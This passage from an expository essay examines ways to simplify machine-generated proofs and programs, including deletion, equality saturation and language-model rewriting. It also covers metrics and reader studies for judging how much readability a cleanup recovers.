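The toy program suggests why deletion helps more often than it hurts. Code that has no effect on any training case may still affect other inputs, and the search never selected for correct behavior on those inputs. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that large programs contain many special-purpose pieces that fit individual training cases. Consistent with this, most of the repaired programs ended up small, usually with fewer than about 25 pieces. This may be partly because easy problems have short solutions, but the repairs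 are direct evidence that deletion helps, because each one compares a program with a shortened copy of itself.

The exceptions are a reason to run the unseen tests again after simplifying. On the Double Letters problem, one of the six evolved programs accounted for nearly all the damage. It was correct before simplification, but only 37 of the 100 copies that the simplest method produced still passed. The program evidently contained code needed for some inputs but not for any training case.

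The five versions differed little. The simplest version produced the shortest programs but had the lowest average rank for passing unseen tests, though that difference was not statistically significant. Helmuth and colleagues recommend always simplifying Push programs and consider the choice of version less important.

*Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) found a similar benefit for another kind of evolved program. On average over 18 problems, 79.9% of the programs that passed the training cases also worked on all the unseen cases, compared with 84.3% of the final, simplified programs. In the runs that reached the shortest known length, every final program worked on all the unseen cases.

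Random deletion suits Push especially well because any sequence of Push instructions is a valid program. In Python, deleting a single symbol usually causes a syntax error, so deleting whole statements makes more sense. Many of those attempts will also fail, but each failure uses only one run of the evaluator.

### Equality saturation

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data points, often with genetic programming. The evolved formulas tend to have redundant parameters, which are adjustable numbers that add nothing to the range of curves the formula can describe. In the first formula below, x is the input and the three p's are parameters:

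```
p1*(x + p2) + p3*x
p1*x + p1*p2 + p3*x
(p1 + p3)*x + p1*p2
q1*x + q2
```

All four lines describe the same straight line, with q1 = p1 + p3 and q2 = p1 × p2, so two parameters are enough. Extra parameters make the formula harder to read and can make it harder for a computer to find the best-fitting values.

The second line is longer than the first, so a program that accepts only shorter formulas would never reach the fourth. Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every version. It applies a list of algebraic rules wherever they fit and adds each result to a data structure called an e-graph, which groups equivalent expressions and stores their shared parts only once. It continues until the rules produce nothing new or it reaches a limit, and then picks the version that scores best on a chosen measure, such as having the fewest parameters. If it continues until the rules produce nothing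 new, the order in which it applies them doesn't matter, unlike with Metamath's minimizer.

In 2023, de França and Kronberger used this method to look for redundant parameters in the output of popular symbolic regression programs. According to the summary in *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), all the programs they tested produced redundant parameters to some extent. Simplifying the formulas with SymPy, a widely used algebra library, sometimes increased the number of parameters, while equality saturation removed almost all the redundant ones. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) describes a later use of e-graphs during the search itself, to detect formulas equivalent to ones already tried.

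If every rule is valid, the new formula equals the old one for every input, which is the strongest of the three guarantees. However, some familiar rules aren't always valid. Replacing x/x with 1 changes the result at x = 0, and rearranging a sum can change how a computer rounds it. The method is also much easier to apply to formulas than to programs with loops and calls to outside libraries.

Helmuth and colleagues point out that algebraic rewriting can't repair a program that fails on new inputs, because it leaves the program's outputs unchanged. Random deletion can, but only because it doesn't guarantee the same output on every input. Deletion is therefore better when the evolved program may contain mistakes, and rewriting with equality saturation is better when the user already trusts the formula and wants a clearer one.

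### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can give variables meaningful names, merge repeated code and replace a clumsy loop with a standard function, but it can also change what the program does. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) measured how often this happens by having six models rewrite correct Python programs. Half the prompts asked for simpler code and half for faster code, and every prompt told the model to return the program unchanged if it couldn't improve it safely.

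Of the 4,368 rewrites, 3,538 ran without errors or timeouts. A fuzzer then ran the old and new versions of each program on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs, and a single different output counted as a change in behavior. By this test, 26% of the rewrites changed what the program did. The rate ranged from 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, an open model. Rewrites meant to simplify the code changed its behavior at least as often as those meant to speed it up.

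The programs came from three benchmarks that also have ordinary tests, so Dristi and Dwyer could see how many of the changes those tests would have missed.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Rewrites that changed behavior | Share of those that passed all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 7.7 | 22% | 21% |
| MBPP (short functions) | 3.0 | 25% | 22% |
| APPS (whole programs) | 21.2 | 32% | 22% |

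The ordinary tests missed about a fifth of the changes, and the benchmark with the most tests per problem did no better than the others. If all the equivalent rewrites passed the tests, about 7% of the rewrites that passed behaved differently from the original. This figure is more useful to someone who keeps only rewrites with an unchanged score, although an evaluator with more varied inputs would catch more of the changes.

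Current models probably have lower rates than these. The strongest of the six, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and it changed the behavior of only 8.5% of the HumanEval functions it simplified. But the figure was 20% for whole programs, and evolved files can be much longer than the benchmark programs.

Other recent studies use weaker checks. *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026) had GPT-4o refactor Python classes ten times each, and about eight in ten classes passed all their unit tests in every run. *REFINE* (2026) checks whether a rewrite keeps features such as the names and inputs of public methods, the conditions and the error handling. Depending on the model, 82% to 90% of the rewrites passed all the checks. The checks don't run the code, and *REFINE* states that they don't prove its behavior is the same.

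No checker rejects bad rewrites of a program, so the user needs a test that catches them. Fuzzing each rewrite against the original takes little compute when the program runs quickly, and the user can also run the evaluator. Starting with deletion helps, because the model then has less code to break in later rewrites.

### Programs that became formulas

One of AlphaEvolve's programs became much clearer when its own model rewrote it. The task was a disguised version of a classic puzzle: how far can a stack of n blocks, each of width 1, stick out over the edge of a table without falling? The answer is half of

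```
H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n
```

The first correct program worked down from the top block. It placed each block half a width behind the average position of the blocks above it, then shifted the whole stack as far out as it could go. In the next round, the model noticed the connection with H(n) and replaced the procedure with a formula. Leaving out a small allowance for rounding errors and counting from k = 0 at the bottom, the formula is

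```
position of block k = (H(n) - H(n-k-1)) / 2
```

Here we can prove that the two methods agree. By the formula, a block with m blocks above it is H(m)/2 behind the top one. The blocks above it are H(0)/2, H(1)/2 and so on up to H(m−1)/2 behind the top one, where H(0) is 0. Their average is (H(m) − 1)/2, and adding half a width gives H(m)/2 again. The formula also makes it clear, as the procedure does not, that a tall enough stack can reach out any distance, because H(n) grows without limit. The puzzle is well known, so the example shows that a model can recognize familiar mathematics in a program, but not that it can find new mathematics there.

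For new results, the team passed AlphaEvolve's programs to Deep Think, a Google model that writes mathematical arguments. One problem was to make a Kakeya set, which contains a line in every direction, as small as possible. The coordinates of the space come from a number system with p elements, where p is prime. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's program gave a set that can be written in a few lines using the squares of that number system. Deep Think found a formula for the set's exact size and proved it, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

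In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, which explained why the size of the set didn't follow a simple polynomial. AlphaProof couldn't formalize that proof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. When they compared the construction with earlier work, they found that, after a trivial change of variables, it was identical to a known one except in a three-dimensional part of the space.

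### A construction that people simplified into a better one

The related problem of Nikodym sets led to the most thorough simplification. For every point in the space, a Nikodym set must contain a line through that point, though the point itself may be missing. Again the goal is a small set, so the question is how many points one can remove. Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym Set Constructions over Finite Fields*, describes how the answer developed. In three dimensions, with q elements in the number system, it went roughly like this:

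1. AlphaEvolve's program removed eight surfaces of the form z = xⁱy, where i runs from −4 to 4 but is not 0. Each has about q² points, so this removes about 8q².
2. Deep Think replaced the 4 with an adjustable number and argued, without a full proof, that one could remove about 2q² log q points.
3. On reading the argument, the mathematicians realized that removing the same number of points at random works too, and that this is easy to prove.
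4. They also saw that simpler surfaces should work better. A typical line misses a surface of degree 2 with probability 1/2, but misses one of high degree with probability of only about 0.37. With about q² lines through each point, one can therefore remove more surfaces of degree 2 before some point has no line left. This suggests a total of about 2.89 q² log q points.

Deep Think then found a flaw in the last idea. A line through a point on a surface of degree 2 usually meets the surface at a second point, so the points on the removed surfaces have too few lines left. Tao got around this by putting some random points back, an idea he says didn't come from an AI tool. He then proved a total of about 2.44 q² log q, which beats random removal, and left 2.89 q² log q as a conjecture. The published proof is entirely human-written.

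The improvement came from working out why the program's output was good and then discarding most of the details. A refactoring that preserved the program's behavior would have kept the eight complicated surfaces.

Sometimes people can learn from a program's output without understanding the program. In work on the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the entropy of combinations of two random numbers, the team used AlphaEvolve to find good probability distributions for hundreds of versions of the problem. The plotted distributions looked like bell curves on a grid. This suggested a general formula for one family of cases, which Tao could prove up to constant factors.

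### Outputs that stayed opaque

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of 67 problems and matched it for 36. Many of the solutions show no pattern that anyone has been able to use.

One problem is to find a function whose autoconvolution (the function combined with itself) is as close as possible to a flat block, where a score of 1 would be a perfect match. Other researchers had reached 0.9016, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. Georgiev and colleagues call the function highly irregular and hard even to plot. Shortening the program that found it wouldn't make the function clearer.

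Another problem is to overlap n thin triangles, each at a different angle, so that they cover as little area as possible. A known construction by Keich positions each triangle using the binary digits of its number. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat this construction for particular values of n within an hour or two, but with irregular arrangements. When the team asked for a short, readable program that works for every n, the results were worse than Keich's for large n. AlphaEvolve wrote competitive general programs, also based on binary digits, only after the team suggested Keich's construction as a starting point.

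An object that is hard to understand can still be useful if it fits into an existing proof. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes using AlphaEvolve to find gadgets, small structures that help prove that a computing problem is hard to solve even approximately. The new gadgets are far more complex than earlier ones, but each is finite, so a computer can check that it has the properties the proof needs.

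An opaque object is hard to extend. In a post on Mastodon, Tao describes a problem about sets of whole numbers that have few distinct sums but many distinct differences. A 2007 construction used a specific recipe to build a set of about 30,000 numbers, which gave an exponent of 1.14465 (higher is better). AlphaEvolve searched without a recipe and found a set of 54,265 numbers that raised the exponent to 1.1584. Soon afterwards, another paper used a modified version of the old recipe to reach 1.17305. Its set has more than 10^43546 members, too many to list, so it could only have come from a rule that people understood well enough to scale up.

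## Judging how much readability has been recovered

A length reduction compares a cleaned proof with the machine's first version, so it depends heavily on how long that version was. Suppose one prover proves a theorem in 1,000 tokens and another takes 10,000, and a cleanup program turns both proofs into the same 400-token text. The reductions are 60% and 96%, but the reader gets the same proof.

A large reduction can also come from removing information a reader needs. Shortening the proof that abc = −56 removed 95% of its tokens, including the values of b and c. Judging a cleanup also requires a human-written proof of the same theorem for comparison, and some evidence from people who read the result.

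### The recovered share

Take three proofs of one theorem: the machine's original, the cleaned version, and a proof by a person. Give each a cost, such as its number of tokens. Then

```
recovered share = (machine − cleaned) / (machine − human)
```

The recovered share is the length that the cleanup removed, divided by the machine proof's excess length over the person's proof. If the machine's proof has 1,000 tokens, the cleaned proof has 400 and the person's has 250, then the cleanup removed 600 of the 750 excess tokens, and the recovered share is 80%.

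The share still makes a cleanup look better when it starts from a very bad proof. With the 10,000-token original, it would be 98%. It therefore helps to compare the cleaned proof with the person's as well. Here the cleaned proof is 1.6 times as long, whichever prover wrote the original.

If the cleaned proof had only 75 tokens, the share would be 123%. The program may have found a better argument than the person did, as in Renshaw's lemma about a sequence, or it may have replaced the argument with brute force. Someone has to read the proof to find out. When the machine's proof is no longer than the person's, as with GPT-f's 23 short Metamath proofs, there is nothing to recover and the formula doesn't apply.

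A mathlib proof that reviewers have polished is a stricter standard than a first working draft, so anyone who quotes a share of readability recovered should say which kind of human proof they compared against.

Published datasets tend to include machine-written proofs and their shortened versions, but not human-written proofs of the same statements. Gu and colleagues, for example, released both versions for 194 miniF2F problems and 75 PutnamBench problems. Calculating the share of readability recovered would also require human-written Lean proofs. Compfiles, the collection that Renshaw searched, could supply some of them where a person wrote the proof and the statements match.

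The 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs from Lu and colleagues lack a third proof, one produced by a shortener. A model made the long proofs by padding the short ones, and some of the theorems come from mathlib, so those pairs presumably contain a human proof and a longer machine version of it. Running a shortener on the longer version would supply the third proof, but the result would show how well the shortener removes deliberate padding, which may be easier to remove than the detours in a proof found by search.

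### Human-written proofs as a control

Lu and colleagues' system removed 70% to 88% of the tokens from machine-written competition proofs, but also 20% to 34% from human-written research proofs. Part of any reduction is therefore ordinary compression unrelated to proof search. Subtracting one figure from the other would not show how large that part is, because the two groups contain different theorems.

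A fairer test is to run the same shortener on a machine's proof and a person's proof of the same theorem. Suppose that, in the invented case, the shortener also cuts the person's proof from 250 tokens to 200. The shortened machine proof is then twice as long as the shortened human proof, although it is only 1.6 times as long as the human original. If the 200-token proof is used as the human baseline, the recovered share falls from 80% to 75%.

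The lower figure is the better estimate of how much redundancy the shortener removed. For readability, the original 250 tokens may be the better target, because the person may have written the other 50 to help the reader. Ahuja and colleagues give a human-written proof that something belongs to the product of two sets exactly when it is a pair with one part from each. The proof treats the two directions separately and shows which pair to use. Their shortened version replaces this with an automatic simplification and a general search tactic. The loss is small for such a basic fact, but the shortener removed an explanation rather than clutter left by a search.

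### What remains of Seed-Prover's Problem 1

Seed-Prover's Lean proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 IMO had 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart, and Gu and colleagues later removed 43.8% of its tokens. If the characters shrank at the same rate, the proof would still be about nine times as long as the informal one:

```
16 × (1 − 0.438) ≈ 9
```

This estimate is calculated from two published figures, not measured. It could be too high or too low, because a long theorem name and a short one each count as a single token. If the shortened proof relies more on long library names, it has more characters per token than the original.

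The recovered share depends on how long a Lean proof of the same problem would be if a careful person wrote it. The ratio of formal to informal length is called the de Bruijn factor, and it varies partly because some informal texts give much more detail than others. If the person's proof were four times the informal length, the share would be (16 − 9)/(16 − 4), or 58%. It would be 50% at twice the informal length and 78% at seven times. A human-written Lean proof of Problem 1 would show which of these figures is closest, at least for length.

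### What experiments with readers have found

Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, in *In the Head of the Beholder*, tested whether people prefer shorter proofs. Their proofs explained surprising consequences of medical ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how concepts relate. One proof showed how a flawed ontology implied that amputating a finger amputates the whole hand. Sixteen university students who knew some logic each read four proofs, a long and a short one as text, and a long and a short one as a tree.

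The students rated the shorter proofs as easier, but the effect was modest (a standardized coefficient of −0.29). Length and format together explained 14% of the variation in the ratings. When the students ranked the four versions from easiest to hardest, the median rank was 1.5 for the short tree, 2 for both the short text and the long tree, and 3.5 for the long text.

This evidence supports only shortening by hand, where the researchers left out or merged steps they considered easy. A search for fewer tokens removes steps regardless of how easy they are. The experiment also had no objective test of understanding, although an expert watched recordings and judged how well each student followed the proofs. The team excluded one participant who rated the proofs as easy without having understood them.

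Alrabbaa and colleagues also point out that a proof can be too short. A bare list of the facts that imply a conclusion is technically a one-step proof, but the reader still has to work out how the facts interact. A Lean proof consisting of `simp` and a list of theorem names has the same weakness.

People don't always prefer the format that helps them most. In a later study by the same team, 173 people read proofs as text or as trees, some of them interactive. They ranked the trees as more comprehensible but answered questions about the proofs no better with one format than with another. The questions were very hard, with an average score of 2.36 out of 12, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

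Reorganizing a proof can help with one task and hurt with another. Mathematics educators compared ordinary proofs with structured ones, which divide the argument into parts and summarize them. Students who read a structured proof were better at identifying a good summary. They did somewhat worse on questions about justifying individual steps and applying the ideas elsewhere, though most of those differences were not statistically significant. Some students complained that the structured proofs jumped around. A cleanup that extracts many lemmas could have similar effects.

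The token count that Gu and colleagues use leaves out features that can greatly affect readability, such as indentation. In one experiment, 20 programmers, half students and half professionals, worked out what short Java programs would print. They took 179% longer on average when the code had no indentation. The likely reason, which a later experiment with 27 people examined, is that indentation lets readers skip the branches that don't run.

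*What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (2014), a blog post about a paper of the same name, describes an experiment in which programmers had to predict the output of several versions of the same programs. The versions had equal numbers of lines and equally complex branching, and differed only in formatting, variable names and the use of types. The researchers concluded that such superficial-looking features can profoundly affect programmers' performance. This supports leaving names and layout out of any search for brevity, then improving them separately.

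The evidence on the order of proof steps comes closest to testing a specific repair. *The impact of proof steps sequence on proof readability* (Pąk and Schubert, 2016), which Lindsay and colleagues cite as a 2012 work, reports an experiment with human subjects. Lindsay and colleagues' own pebble-counting measure still needs a similar test.

Some recent studies of formal proofs have used human reviewers for other purposes. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), 14 researchers and students judged Lean proofs of 30 of the 48 propositions in Book I of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, they saw the textbook proof and two formal versions, in random order and without clues to which method had produced them. They could also inspect the proof state at every line. The new system's proofs scored an average of 4.52 for following Euclid's steps, compared with 3.68 for those from an earlier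 project, LeanEuclid.

That design is a good model for testing cleaned proofs, but it tested whether formal proofs were faithful to Euclid, and a faithful proof can still be tiring to read. Most machine-written proofs also have no textbook version to compare them with.

*Explorable Proofs* (2026) tested a tool meant to help readers without rewriting the argument. The tool links each part of a written proof to a formal representation that readers can explore. Sixteen people who were comfortable with undergraduate proofs each did one task with the tool and one with a written proof and a chatbot. With so few people, a small benefit would be hard to detect.

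There is less evidence from readers about the main Lean shorteners than about any of these. Gu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues evaluated their systems with automatic measures, and Ahuja and colleagues report no study with maintainers for ImProver 2. Ilin and Nugent's expert review is more informative about what a maintainer wants but covered only one project.

### What the finished text may not contain

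A program can find redundant steps, repeated passages and poor ordering in the text. But the file may not include other things that an author would tell a colleague.

A proof may not show the reason for a step. In the competition problem with ab + a + b = 524, adding 1 to both sides looks arbitrary until the reader sees the next line factor the result. But the proof doesn't show why its author tried factoring first, or whether other approaches would have worked. In a machine-written proof, there may be no reason for a step except that it was likely under the model and the checker accepted the result. The limit of 4 in AlphaEvolve's Nikodym construction was a detail of this kind, and the mathematicians learned more by varying it than they would have by explaining it.

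A finished proof also leaves out the ideas that failed. Seed-Prover, for instance, tries to disprove its conjectures as well as prove them, and a list of the natural-looking ones that turned out to be false could save a mathematician days.

A program can only partly recover good names. It has access to everything a lemma states, but the proof doesn't record what mathematicians usually call the fact, or that it is a special case of a famous result.

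A checker also cannot identify which steps need an explanation. *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* points out that steps obvious to a proof's author are often not obvious to Mizar's checker, and vice versa. A step that the checker verifies easily may still puzzle a reader.

Some of this information exists during the search, when logs can contain disproved conjectures, earlier versions of a program, and the model's notes on what it was trying. Anyone who plans to clean up the result should save these records, because a later rewrite can't recover them.

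### Can a language model supply the missing reasons?

A language model is trained on a great deal of mathematics outside the proof, so it can add information that deleting or reordering steps cannot. AlphaEvolve's model did this when it recognized harmonic numbers in the block-stacking program. Similar but much easier tasks include giving a lemma its usual name and noting that a calculation is polynomial division. A wrong name also does fairly little harm, because the lemma's statement appears next to it.

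Explanations are riskier because Lean ignores comments. Take the proof about two numbers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, which goes through the values of m from 1 to 71 and tries `omega` on each. A model might add this invented comment:

```
-- omega removes every m that is not a multiple of 8
```

The comment is misleading, though it sounds right because m must be a multiple of 8. Eight of the 71 values are multiples of 8, and `omega` left only two. The file compiles exactly as before, but a reader who trusted the comment would misunderstand what the step does and might replace it with something weaker.

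Model-written text about proofs does contain such errors. For example, the strategy bank that Lu and colleagues built contained faulty advice about a + k that had passed a language model's check for mistakes. Ahuja and colleagues don't check the plain-language summaries in ImProver 2's prompts. This is reasonable for their purpose because a bad summary can only waste an attempt, but errors would matter if a project published the summaries as documentation.

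People are not always good judges of such text either. For *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), blog readers saw three write-ups of a proof, one each by a program, an undergraduate and a PhD student, and voted on which was the program's. A surprising number of those who said they were sure were wrong. This is only indirect evidence, because they were judging authorship and not correctness, but it is a reason not to judge an explanation by whether its author sounds as if they understood the proof.

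The risk is much smaller for claims that a computer can test. To check a comment that an assumption is essential, someone can delete the assumption, see whether the proof still works, and look for a counterexample. They can check a comment that a tactic leaves two cases by looking at the proof state. Where possible, it's even better to turn an explanation into a stated intermediate fact, because Lean then checks it every time the file compiles.

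A model that reads only the finished proof can't know why another model chose a step, so a claim about the search, such as "the prover tried induction first", is a guess unless there is a log to confirm it. It is safer to ask the model only why the step works, because that explanation can be checked mathematically.

On balance, a language model is worth using for names, for comments that can be tested, and for drafts that an expert will read. Its explanation of a proof's main idea should not go into a library until someone who understands the proof agrees with it.

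### A test for a cleaned proof or program

The following procedure would estimate recovered readability better than any token count. It needs more readers than most projects have, but a smaller version is possible.

1. **Check the cleaned version.** Confirm that a proof still proves the same statement without new axioms, or that a program still agrees with the original on new inputs.

2. **Find a human version.** Use a proof or program that a competent person wrote for the same task. If possible, run the same shortener on it to see how much ordinary compression the shortener achieves.

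3. **Choose the readers.** They should resemble the people who will use the result, and none of them should have worked on it. More than 40% of the scripts in Mizar's library have more than one author, according to *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial*, so reading someone else's proof in order to change it is a normal part of maintaining a library.

4. **Write the questions and answers in advance.** *SaltBench* (2026) has two useful kinds for programs in Lean. One gives an input and an output and asks whether the output meets the specification. The other asks which of eight named items the main definition uses, directly or through a helper. For a proof, readers could also pick the best summary, say where the argument uses a certain assumption, and decide whether it would survive a small change to the theorem.

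5. **Include a maintenance task.** Rename a library theorem that the proof cites, or change one requirement of the program, and ask readers to repair it. For a program, this tests the reason that most people want cleaner code.

6. **Try the questions on a few people first.** The reader in *SaltBench* was a language model, and it scored between 97% and 100% on both sets of code in the comparison, which left almost no room for either to do better. The very low scores in the study with 173 people caused the opposite problem.

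7. **Show each reader one version per theorem.** Someone who has read the human proof already knows the idea when the machine's proof arrives. With three theorems, a reader can see the machine's version of one, the cleaned version of another and the human version of the third, and the assignment can rotate from reader to reader. Remove comments or names that reveal where a version came from, unless they are part of what the cleanup added.

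8. **Measure performance, and record opinions separately.** *How Do We Read Formal Claims?*, an eye-tracking study of students reading proofs about algorithms, found that their own reports did not accurately identify what went with good results. Opinions are still worth having, since people may avoid a proof that they dislike even if they could understand it.

9. **Test any explanations that a model wrote.** Give some readers the cleaned proof with the explanations and others the same proof without them. Include questions that a reader could get wrong by trusting a false explanation.

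The formula for the recovered share also works with readers' time. Suppose readers take 30 minutes to answer the questions correctly with the machine's proof, 22 with the cleaned one and 14 with the human one. The share is 8/16, or 50%, even if token counts for the same proofs gave 80%. A report should give the three times next to the share, because a difference of a minute or two can change it greatly when the machine's proof is nearly as easy as the human one.

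By the usual statistical standards, a study of this kind needs about 150 independent answers for each version to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 60%. Twenty-seven readers who each answered six questions on each of three theorems would give 162. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so a few dozen more readers would be safer.

A maintainer can get some idea of how readable a single cleaned-up proof is by asking one colleague to read it, explain the main idea in a few sentences, and say what each assumption is for. If the explanation is wrong or the colleague can't give one, the proof needs more work, however short it is.
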